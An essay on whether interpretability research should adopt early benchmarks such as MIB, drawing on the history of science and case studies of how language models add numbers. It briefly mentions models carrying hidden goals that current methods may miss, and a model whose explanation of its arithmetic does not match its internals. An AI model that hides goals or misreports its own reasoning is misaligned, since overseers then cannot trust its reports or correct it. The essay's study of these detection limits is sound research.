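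In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault partly solved this problem by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. If two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass agree in ice and in boiling water, but read 300 and 305 degrees in the same hot oil, they can't both be right, and you can know this without any theory of heat. Regnault found that mercury thermometers disagreed like this, while air thermometers agreed much better. This didn't prove that air thermometers were correct, but when Lord Kelvin later gave temperature a theoretical definition, they turned out to be very nearly so.

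I find this the most encouraging precedent for testing interpretability methods early. Regnault could in effect rank instruments before anyone knew what they measured because his test required only consistency. Researchers could similarly train the same tool twice from different random starting points and see whether it finds the same features. This test doesn't specify what the features should be, so it avoids step 1 of the objection. However, it can't detect a method that is consistently wrong, like the one that produced very consistent photographs of mesosomes.

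People may also resist numbers for a less flattering reason. Shryock (1961), in *The History of Quantification in Medical Science*, remarks that when people first try to quantify a discipline, others often feel that something is lost by measuring it. Goethe felt this way about biology. It would be unfair to say the same of Olah and Jermyn, given how many numbers their own group publishes, and an argument can be sound whatever feeling motivates it. Still, many past predictions that a subject was too rich to quantify now look mistaken.

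### Sharing materials, values and rankings

The most famous agreement in early molecular biology was about which organisms to study, rather than how to test methods. In the early 1940s, each laboratory tended to study its own phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In 1944 Max Delbrück persuaded colleagues to concentrate on seven of them, T1 to T7, all grown on one strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which made results from different laboratories comparable. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used one of the seven, T2, in the experiment that convinced many biologists that genes consist of DNA.

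The agreement fixed the materials and left researchers free to ask their own questions, but the materials limited what they could find. Some phages don't kill the bacterium immediately but lie dormant inside it and pass to its descendants. None of the seven agreed phages does this, and Delbrück was sceptical of reports that any phage did. André Lwoff in Paris established around 1950 that some do, using a different species of bacterium. Soon afterwards, Esther Lederberg found a dormant phage in another strain of *E. coli*. Dormant phages became very important for understanding how cells switch genes on and off, and researchers who had kept strictly to the agreement could not have found them.

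Interpretability researchers already have a similar arrangement without a treaty, since many of them study the same open models, such as GPT-2 small and Gemma 2. The phage story suggests that sharing models is valuable and restricts research much less than sharing tasks does, but that some people should always work on something else.

Physicists had to standardise values. In the late 1920s they were using many inconsistent figures for basic constants, as Bokulich and Bocchi (2024), in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, recount. This undermined attempts to compare results across laboratories, which is very much the complaint that led to MIB. Raymond Birge of Berkeley went through the literature and worked out a best value for each constant, sometimes reprocessing other people's raw data. For the speed of light he compared three experiments:

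| Experiment | Kilometres per second | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson (1927) | 299,796 | ±4 |
| Mercier (1924) | 299,700 | ±30 |
| Rosa and Dorsey (1907), as published | 299,710 | ±30 |
| Rosa and Dorsey, as corrected by Birge | 299,790 | ±10 |

Michelson's and Mercier's results differ by 96 kilometres per second, more than three times Mercier's stated error. Putting the values side by side shows that something is wrong with at least one experiment. Kuhn arrived at Berkeley in 1956, and Bokulich and Bocchi think Birge's comparisons of such values helped to shape his view of what measurement is good for. Kuhn argued that precise numbers contribute to discovery mainly by exposing anomalies, which show scientists where to look for something new. But Birge could rely on physicists agreeing about what "the speed of light" meant, and on equations that tied the constants to one another.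 Interpretability has no equations linking, say, the faithfulness of a circuit to the quality of its features.

The clearest success for a leaderboard in biology is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The organisers give entrants the chemical sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published, and then compare the predictions with the real structures. The main score, out of 100, is the average of the percentages of a protein's building blocks that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. Progress was slow for years, and the contest made this hard to hide. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4, and hardly anyone disputed that it was a breakthrough.

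CASP began 36 years after John Kendrew's group published the first structure of a protein. By then biologists agreed on what a structure was and had slow but reliable ways to determine one. The contest also never required entrants to explain how a protein folds, and much of that question remained open after AlphaFold succeeded. A similar contest in interpretability could produce excellent predictors of what a model will do without explaining how the model does it, which is roughly what Yogesh fears.

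The cases in which people did standardise something differ in what they had to check it against:

| Case | What people standardised | What they checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope test objects, from the 1820s | A ranking of instruments | Fine markings, later lines of known spacing |
| Thermometers, 1840s | Measurements | Other thermometers of the same type |
| Spectral lines, 1868 | Measurements | Repeated measurement of the same lines |
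| Physical constants, from the 1920s | Values | Other experiments and accepted equations |
| Phages, 1944 | Materials | Nothing, since it was not a test |
| CASP, from 1994 | A ranking of methods | Structures determined in the laboratory |

Both public rankings scored entries against an answer that didn't depend on the competing methods. Where people had no such answer, they standardised materials or measurements and benefited. This pattern is weak evidence, because there are only six cases and people are more likely to remember standards that worked than ones that failed. But it fits the trouble interpretability researchers have had building benchmarks, since natural models don't come with an independent answer.

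### Networks are not organisms

All of these comparisons assume that studying a network is enough like studying a cell, but in some ways studying a network is far easier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, rerun an experiment with the same result, and intervene at any point as precisely as they like. A biologist with the same access would know every reaction in every cell of the body. Researchers have this access and still don't understand what the network is doing, so they probably need something other than better data about its parts.

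The comparison with early microscopy supports the objection in one respect. Early microscopists lacked both good pictures and good concepts, and better lenses helped with both. Interpretability researchers can already read a model's activations exactly, but they mostly lack the concepts to explain them. Their artefacts tend to come from the tools they use to interpret the activations. A sparse autoencoder or a replacement model can produce something like a mesosome, a supposed bacterial structure that turned out to be an artefact of preparing cells for electron microscopy.

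Early interpretability benchmarks are in one respect safer than the history of biology suggests. A biologist who abandoned a standard phage lost years of lab work. If interpretability researchers decide that a suite used the wrong score, they can rerun the old methods on the same model with a new one, often within days, so a bad choice wastes less work. But rerunning the methods doesn't help a researcher whose unexpected finding had no place in the suite.

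The other big difference is that interpretability's object of study keeps changing. Delbrück's strain of *E. coli* still grows in laboratories, so biologists can compare a new result with one from 1944. Companies replace their language models within months, sometimes before anyone has finished a case study of the old one. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that similar features and circuits would form in different networks. They had found curve detectors in four image classifiers, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, but called their evidence anecdotal. If the hope proved mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

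Biologists could take 174 years to get from Hooke to Schwann because cells stayed the same in the meantime. Language models keep changing, so the people studying them can't count on having that long. A fixed benchmark suite also becomes dated as models change. GPT-2 small, one of MIB's models, dates from 2019. Its weights are public, so researchers can study it indefinitely, but they have to check with each new generation of models whether what they learn from it still applies.

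## Can a fixed benchmark register an unexpected mechanism? The case of addition

Addition is one of the few language model abilities that researchers have studied both with and without a benchmark. In MIB, entrants try to find a "carry-the-one" variable, while several other groups simply tried to find out how models add. Comparing the results is a fairly direct test of step 3 of the objection, that a suite may give no credit for a mechanism its writers did not imagine.

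### The carry test

Most people learn at school to add in columns. For 17 + 25, they add 7 and 5 to get 12, write down the 2, carry the 1, and add it to the tens digits to get 42. Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that language models do the same. In their algorithm, the carry is a variable that equals 1 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.

To score an entry, the organisers give the model 17 + 25 but replace the activity that supposedly holds the carry with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47. The ones digits of 30 and 47 add up to 7, so the carry is 0, and with that value the algorithm answers 32. If the model also answers 32, the entry gets this pair right. The pair is useful because 32 isn't the correct answer to either sum. If the replaced activity had held the tens digit of the answer, the model would have answered 72, and if it had held nothing relevant,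 the model would still have answered 42.

Half of the pairs are random, like this one. For the other half, the builders chose a second sum that has the opposite carry but shares much else with the first, such as 11 + 71 for 17 + 75. These pairs are less informative. With the carry set to 0, the algorithm answers 17 + 75 with 82 instead of 92, but 82 is also the correct answer to 11 + 71. An entry that had found only the answer's tens digit, not the carry, would therefore get this pair right.

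The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method got right, averaged over the model's layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last row is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) with a non-linear step in its training, the only entry for the carry in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
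| Plain numbers | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| All of the activity at once | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| DAS with a non-linear step | no entry | 53 (65) |

An entry that changed nothing would score about 25%. It would get half of the random pairs right, because in about half of them both sums have the same carry, and it would get all the other pairs wrong. The averages for Gemma 2 are not far above that, and Mueller and colleagues describe its results as "at chance". On Llama 3.1, DAS seems to have half found something. But when they looked at the two kinds of pair separately, they saw "total failure" on the random ones, and concluded that DAS had probably found the tens digit. (An entry that got 30% of the random pairs right and all of the others would average 65%, the best score in the table.)

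Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may have no carry variable, or they may represent it non-linearly, in which case DAS would miss it because it looks for fixed directions in the activity. They hope that methods with more complex features will do better, and say that beating their scores will require "genuine progress". The 2025 entry didn't beat those scores. On another of MIB's tasks, the same method raised the average score for finding a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70, so its failure to improve on the carry probably doesn't just reflect a poor method.

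MIB's circuit track doesn't assume that the model uses a carry. On this track, the averaged-gradient method found circuits that match Llama 3.1's behaviour on addition almost perfectly, with a CMD of 0.00, but that score doesn't show what the circuits compute.

### What people found without looking for a carry

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found parallel routes to the answer. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these give 95. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, as in the method taught in school, because the rough estimate is accurate to within about five, and only one number between 87 and 97 ends in 5.

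*Circuit Tracing* reports a test of this. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the rough estimate stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. This result fits the graph, but suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

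The feature for "a 6 plus a 9" was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year and nobody would have thought to test addition. The first volume dates from 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "a 9 plus a 9", the model predicted 1998.

*Circuit Tracing* also explains why the model needs memorised pairs of digits. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums together use the same four inputs as the first two. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. This argument doesn't rule out a carry feature, because "the ones digits add up to 10 or more" is itself a threshold.

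When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had carried the 1. Nothing in the graph supports this, but that doesn't prove the model has no carry, because they get satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even their successful graphs show a small fraction of what the model does.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already described something similar in four open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They plotted the activity of individual neurons for different pairs of numbers, and many plots showed simple patterns. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range a little more likely. They concluded that the models add and subtract with a "bag of heuristics", in which many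 such rules each push slightly towards the right answer.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each kind of arithmetic, and 91% of these matched a type of heuristic the researchers had defined. Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. The model still got most of the affected prompts right, as you'd expect if several heuristics support each answer. Nikankin and colleagues could only look for patterns that people recognise, and they accept that this limits their account.

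Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers. They described a number a by nine quantities, which are a itself and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a dial. To add 36 and 59, start with their last digits on the dial with ten marks, where 6 is six tenths of a turn and 9 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, so the hand points to 5. The full turn, which corresponds to the carried 1 in written addition, doesn't change where the hand points. The tens digit comes from the dial with a hundred marks, where adding 36 and 59 brings the hand to 95.

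In GPT-J, the nine quantities worked almost as well as the real activity. When the researchers put the real activity for a number into a different sum, the score of the matching answer rose by up to 8.34 points. Activity rebuilt from the nine quantities raised it by 7.21 points, and activity rebuilt from a polynomial raised it by only 3.09. But the researchers could not isolate the step in which the model adds the angles, and they suspect that adding angles may be one of several methods a model uses.

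These three accounts overlap. *Circuit Tracing* treats the rough and precise features as similar to slow and fast dials, although some, such as features for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a dial. Only Kantamneni and Tegmark studied Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in MIB's carry test, and their evidence was weaker for it than for their other models. None of the three studied the other, Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma 2 models take each digit as a separate token, so they need some extra way to combine the digits. It is quite possible that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds without carrying but Gemma 2 2B carries.

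### Evidence that keeps the carry alive

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found something closer to school arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Different groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds of the answer. If you give the model 347 + 231 but replace the activity of the units group with its activity on 261 + 512, which ends in 3, the answer should change from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group's activity changed the answer as predicted 51% of the time. This supports the idea that the model adds in columns, but the main experiments used only sums without carries.

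A carry could also exist in a form that DAS would miss. According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), when a model adds several numbers, its activity clusters by the digit it should write, and each cluster separates further by the carry from the column to the right. If the direction of that separation varies between clusters, no single direction will capture the carry. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found such variation for digits, though not for carries. A direction that changed a digit in one context failed in another until the researchers rotated it to fit.

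These results make a non-linear carry more plausible, but being able to read a carry from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which studied Llama 3 8B Instruct by reading information out of its layers, gives the same warning about its own findings.

### What a low score can mean

An entry can score well on the carry only if the model has a carry, the entrant looked where it is, and the entrant's method can isolate it in the form it takes. A low score shows that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which one. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in general. This ambiguity causes more trouble for a leaderboard than for an ordinary experiment, because ranking methods by score requires treating the score as a fact about the method.

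Trying to beat the baseline makes sense only if the model represents a carry. If Llama 3.1 does add without one, a method that isolated exactly what the model represents would score badly. Entrants could still climb the leaderboard by finding something that usually goes along with the carry, such as the tens digit, or by using a method flexible enough to compute the carry itself, so the ranking would reward mistakes. Someone who found the rough estimate and the last digit in Llama 3.1 would have nothing to submit for this task.

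All four people who wrote the heuristics study also worked on MIB, and Aaron Mueller was one of MIB's two lead authors, so the team knew that models might not carry. They more likely chose the carry because it is very easy to test than because they overlooked other mechanisms. A carry has two values, and changing it has an exact effect on the answer, whereas changing one heuristic out of dozens only makes some answers a little less likely. If that was the reason, step 3 of the objection needs a small correction to allow for suites that omit a mechanism their writers know about because it doesn't suit the scoring.

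Supporters of MIB can reply that the low scores were themselves a discovery, because the same methods did well on other tasks with the same models. DAS located the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions with an average score of 77% on both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and over 90% at the best layer. This rules out mundane explanations such as faulty software. When methods that usually work all fail on one variable, the variable becomes suspect, as Mueller and colleagues wrote in their paper. MIB also supplied the kind of precise expectation that Kuhn thought necessary for noticing an anomaly.

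This reply is partly right. The scores are evidence against a linear carry in the places where the entrants looked. But for Llama 3.1 the leaderboard score looked like partial success, much as oxygen looked like ordinary air in the test of the 1770s. The failure became clear only when Mueller and colleagues separated the two kinds of pair and asked what else could have produced the right answers, as a careful author of a case study would. The anomaly also gave no hint of what the models do instead. The rival accounts came from people who looked at what individual neurons and features respond to.

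### Letting entrants bring their own algorithm

Supporters can also point out that MIB's method does not depend on the carry. Interchange intervention accuracy works for any algorithm with named variables, so the organisers could let entrants submit their own algorithms and specify where the variables are located in the model. This would help a good deal, because rival accounts of addition make different predictions.

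Suppose the original sum is 14 + 27 = 41 and the second is 26 + 32 = 58. An entrant who thinks the model adds in columns swaps in the tens digit of the second answer and predicts 51. An entrant who thinks the model uses rough estimates swaps in "about 58" and leaves the last digit alone. The nearest number to 58 that ends in 1 is 61, so this entrant predicts 61. Testing a few hundred pairs like this on one model would compare the two accounts more fairly than the existing studies do, because those studies used different measures and mostly different models.

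The scoring would have to change, though. If entrants choose their own variables, the easiest way to win is to choose a trivial one. Mueller and colleagues note that swapping all of the last-layer activity at the last word always transfers the answer, so the hypothesis "the model represents the answer" would score 100% without explaining anything. The benchmark would need to give more credit to algorithms that break the task into steps, and there is no agreed way to weigh the number of steps against accuracy. It would also need test pairs on which the submitted algorithms disagree, which the organisers can write only after they have seen the entries. Finally, it would need to score heuristic accounts on the changes in probability they predict, since they rarely predict a single new answer.

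The organisers would also want a model that is known to carry, so that they could tell a weak method from a false hypothesis. They could train one, as InterpBench trained models to follow other programs. If DAS found the carry there and not in Llama 3.1, a linear carry in Llama 3.1 would become much less likely. They could also use a model that writes out its working, so that the carry appears in the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies distributed alignment to this case, changing the carry into one column while keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed.

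A benchmark along these lines would still not generate the idea of a rough estimate plus a last digit, but it could test the idea properly once someone had proposed it. To enter it, that person would have to specify exactly how rough the estimate is. The graph for 36 + 59 has features of several different precisions, and if "about 56" were swapped into a sum like 14 + 27, whose answer ends in 1, the result could be either 51 or 61.

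## Can case studies be trusted without scores?

The best accounts of how language models add numbers came from case studies that nobody had ranked. The case against early leaderboards depends on researchers finding the mistakes in such studies, above all by intervening on the model (step 5). Several mistakes from neighbouring fields show how hard it can be to find them.

### Maps that outlived the network

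The simplest kind of saliency map shows, for each pixel of an image, how much a network's score for "bird" would change if the pixel changed slightly. By 2018 researchers had proposed many refinements, often guided by how convincing the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports a test in which researchers replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output back towards the image. This eventually erased everything the network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed a great deal. The simple maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same throughout. In a second test, the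 researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though its shape explained the answer.

The saliency maps looked sensible because they mostly traced edges in the picture. An edge detector, a simple program with no network, produces very similar images. Olah and Jermyn use saliency maps as an example of structure that comes from the wrong place, so this case doesn't refute their standard. But nobody could have detected this fault by looking at a map. Researchers needed a control experiment, in which they ran the same procedure where there was nothing to find.

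Measuring the maps didn't settle the matter either, because somebody still had to decide which comparison mattered. With integrated gradients, a popular method, people could still make out the bird after several blocks had become random. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the old and new maps by the size of their values, the two remained similar. When they also considered whether each value was positive or negative, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

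Controls need checking too. *Sanity Checks* used ordinary image tasks, while *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) designed tasks with more than one object in each image. One network learned to identify the digit in an image, and another learned to identify the shape beside it. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. The images may therefore have contributed as much to the original failure as the method did. The later paper points out that nobody knows what a correct map would look like, though it doesn't dispute that a map which ignores the network is useless for explaining it.

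### The Donkey Kong transistor

Interventions are usually better evidence than pictures, but they can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up sequences of three video games as the chip's "behaviours".

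"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a neuroscientist might have claimed to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". That conclusion would be absurd even though the result is repeatable, because the transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need and another doesn't.

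Other methods did little better. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none had a direct connection with it. A technique for summarising the activity of the whole chip picked out its clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them does little to explain how the chip computes.

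Only part of this carries over to language models. Removing a transistor shows only whether something breaks. Swapping Texas for California is a stricter test, because merely damaging a part the answer depends on would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". Jonas and Kording suggest that their removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can approximate this by choosing prompts that differ in only one respect.

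The problem of labels does carry over. Removing one particular transistor really does stop only Donkey Kong, and the mistake is to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". An attribution graph contains many such labels. *Circuit Tracing* reports that the feature for "a 6 plus a 9" was first mislabeled as a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the text that tended to follow it. Addition is simple enough to plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which made it possible to correct the label. Nobody can make such a plot for features involved in refusing harmful requests, and the paper says its labels are likely to be much less reliable there.

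Jonas and Kording could recognise their false leads because they already knew how the chip worked. They recommend testing methods on systems like this before trusting them on brains, and remark that sciences often do well when people can measure how a project is going. This supports using scores, specifically scores on models whose workings are already known.

### Explanations of random networks

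In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of places tested, found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan measures thousands of places, and testing 10,000 of them with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each should produce about ten false alarms.

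Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its activity for signs of whether each review was positive. Some parts of the activity correlated weakly with the answer, though these correlations would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests. A simple classifier trained on the activity also had some success, because a random network still responds differently to different words, such as "wonderful" and "dreadful". The classifier can learn to tell these responses apart even though the network does nothing useful with the difference.

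Comparing a result with guessing is therefore not enough. Suppose a classifier can read sentiment from a trained network with 70% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. If the same procedure gets 68% from copies of the network with random weights, training accounts for only two points. A researcher can make this comparison a statistical test by using 20 random copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, or just under 5%. Other controls keep the trained network but shuffle the labels or randomly rotate the network's activity. Most of these controls take little compute.

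Interventions have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which intervention-based methods found explanations for random networks, and exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. Networks often have several routes to the same answer, each sufficient by itself, so an experiment that confirms one explanation may confirm a rival equally well. More varied interventions can sometimes distinguish the two. When they can't, it is more honest to report every explanation that fits.

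This is a serious challenge to step 5, but it still allows exploratory work. Méloux and colleagues exempt such work from their rules because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. The rules apply once somebody presents a hypothesis as a finding.

### Which interventions test an attribution graph

Some of the interventions that Lindsey and colleagues use to test their graphs are much more informative than others.

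A feature in a graph can affect many later layers. To change it, the researchers choose an intervention layer, apply the change at every layer up to that point while blocking knock-on effects in those layers, and then let the rest of the model run. Suppose the Dallas feature is at layer 3, the Texas feature at layer 6 and "say Austin" at layer 14, and the intervention layer is 8. The effect on Texas has to match the direct connection in the graph, because nothing before layer 8 can react in any other way, so agreement there is no evidence for the graph. The effect on "say Austin" does test the graph, because mechanisms missing from the graph could overwhelm it, or the chain from Dallas through Texas might not exist in the original model. The team relies most on the model's answer because it comes after all these layers and is easy to read.

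Two other choices make the tests easier to pass. The experimenters keep the attention patterns from the undisturbed run, so an intervention can't change which words the model draws on. They also typically try several intervention layers and report the one with the largest effect. This is a mild version of the salmon problem, though picking a favourable layer is unlikely to turn "Austin" into "Sacramento" by luck. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels beforehand, and they say they tried to choose their case studies before running the validation experiments. If they succeeded, the results didn't influence which examples they chose.

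*Circuit Tracing* also reports tests on many features at once. The team ranked pairs of features by how strongly the graph shows one influencing the other, and again by how much removing the first changed the second. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. The team also made the same change in the original model and in the version that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. A claim about two neighbouring steps therefore has better support than one about a long chain.

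Sometimes the graph leaves out the interesting step. The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The team says that this makes its graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. Neuronpedia, a website for drawing attribution graphs, now supports an extension by the group OpenMOSS that adds components for attention. The site shows a Dallas graph made with it.

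### What a successful example can prove

The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and the published attribution graphs come from those. Lindsey and colleagues call these examples a "biased sample" and "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts.

An existence proof can survive this kind of selection, as Hooke's sighting of cells did. Claude 3.5 Haiku would still have planned its "rabbit" rhyme if the researchers had looked at a thousand other poems and found nothing. But selection is harmless only when a false example is very unlikely. The salmon result was also an existence claim, and it failed because the analysis had thousands of chances to find something.

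Case studies give much weaker support to claims about how common a mechanism is. The team found features for planned words in about half the poems it investigated, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often the model plans its rhymes. In the other poems, the model might not have planned, or the replacement model might have lacked features for the planned words. The team also didn't say that it chose the poems at random.

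Lindsey and colleagues are usually careful about this, but they also write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception". Suppose they had tried 400 prompts, understood 100, and found parallel mechanisms in 90 of those. The true share could be anywhere from 22.5% (90 of 400), if none of the other 300 prompts involved parallel mechanisms, to 97.5% (390 of 400), if all of them did. The successes alone can't narrow this range, because simple mechanisms may be easier or harder to understand than parallel ones. To narrow it, a researcher has to draw a sample of prompts in advance, fix a rule for counting and report the failures, which already amounts to building most of a benchmark.

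The same reasoning applies to safety checks. Finding a hidden goal in a model proves that one exists, but declaring the model free of hidden goals requires ruling out any that the search missed. The team says that people should be only very slightly reassured when its current methods find no problems.

### Replications

Researchers can check a new method by trying it on a behavior that has already been explained. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had traced this ability to neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

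Goodfire trained its own replacement features, drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and picked out the most influential features. It then calculated how strongly each one promoted every possible answer for about a hundred starting years. Many promoted larger numbers, as expected, and the method found them without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted years after about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 1711. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help to compare years, and a fairly influential one promoted small numbers.

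Goodfire hand-picked the features it describes from those that mattered on a single prompt, and suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner picture. It is unclear which study to believe where the new one and the older one differ. The new method may have split one general mechanism into special cases, or the older study may have missed special cases that the model uses. The "known" mechanism itself came from a case study, so it can't settle the question the way a microprocessor's design can.

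In the five-organisation review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the groups that rebuilt the method reproduced many of the original findings, though mostly in small models with less exciting mechanisms. In many cases, error nodes, which are uninterpretable corrections to the replacement model, still hid the important circuits. The review is only partly independent because the method's inventors helped write it.

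The review also describes a fault that replication would not reveal. The replacement features can "shatter" geometric patterns in a model's activity, because they are trained to preserve information but not the shape in which the model holds it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a model can place numbers on something like a dial, but the graphs may show a table of separate digit pairs instead. Every group using these features would then see a table and confirm the others' results, as laboratories once confirmed mesosomes.

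Testing a finding with a different kind of tool is therefore more informative than testing it again with the same kind. In 2026 Arora and colleagues traced circuits in a model's own neurons, without training a replacement model. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. The evidence that models sometimes take this intermediate step now comes from more than one kind of tool.

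Case studies do get corrected, but it can take a while. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. In 2025 a third paper showed, without a leaderboard, that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Until it appeared, readers had no good way to choose between the first two.

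### Errors that a leaderboard would catch

Preventing selective reporting is the clearest reason to have a leaderboard. If everyone has to submit results on the same prompts, a method that works on a quarter of them can't appear to work on all of them. A shared suite would also have quickly exposed the attribution graph's blind spot for attention. On MIB's multiple-choice questions, for instance, entrants have to find where a model represents the position of the right answer, which is close to the part that the graph skipped. The *Circuit Tracing* team found this weakness without a benchmark, but a team less willing to publish its failures might not have reported it.

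A leaderboard would probably have made the saliency problem worse. Before 2018 some researchers were already scoring saliency maps by how well they located the objects in an image. A method that traces edges can score fairly well on such a test without depending on the network, so a ranking might have rewarded the same maps that later failed. Randomising the network's weights exposed those maps because it tested whether they depended on the network rather than how well they matched the image.

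Current interpretability scores have a similar gap. Interchange intervention accuracy, the metric on MIB's variable track, measures how well one hypothesis predicts the effects of swaps. Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can score highly even if the network doesn't work as hypothesised, and that a high score doesn't rule out an incompatible hypothesis. They give the same warning about benchmarks of practical usefulness, which can also produce spurious findings, or dead salmons, if nobody runs a control. An organiser could reduce the danger by also running every entry on randomised copies of the model and publishing both scores. This would catch methods that succeed on any network, but it would miss misleading findings such as a Donkey Kong transistor, which really does affect the game, or a feature table that the replacement model's training imposed on a dial.

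## Have fixed benchmarks displaced exploratory work?

The case against early leaderboards assumes that a ranking draws effort towards whatever it scores (step 6) and that the field loses more from this than it gains (step 7). If hardly anyone changes their plans because of a leaderboard, even a flawed one does little harm. Evidence about the field could confirm or refute at least step 6.

Displacement would mean that people, publications or money moved from exploratory work to scored work because of a benchmark. Growth in scored work alone doesn't show this. Suppose researchers publish 60 exploratory papers and 40 scored ones in one year, and 60 and 140 two years later. The exploratory share has fallen from 60% to 30%, but it's possible that nobody stopped exploring and that the newcomers would never have joined the field without a benchmark. Even if the number of exploratory papers fell,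 something else could have caused it, such as a large laboratory losing interest.

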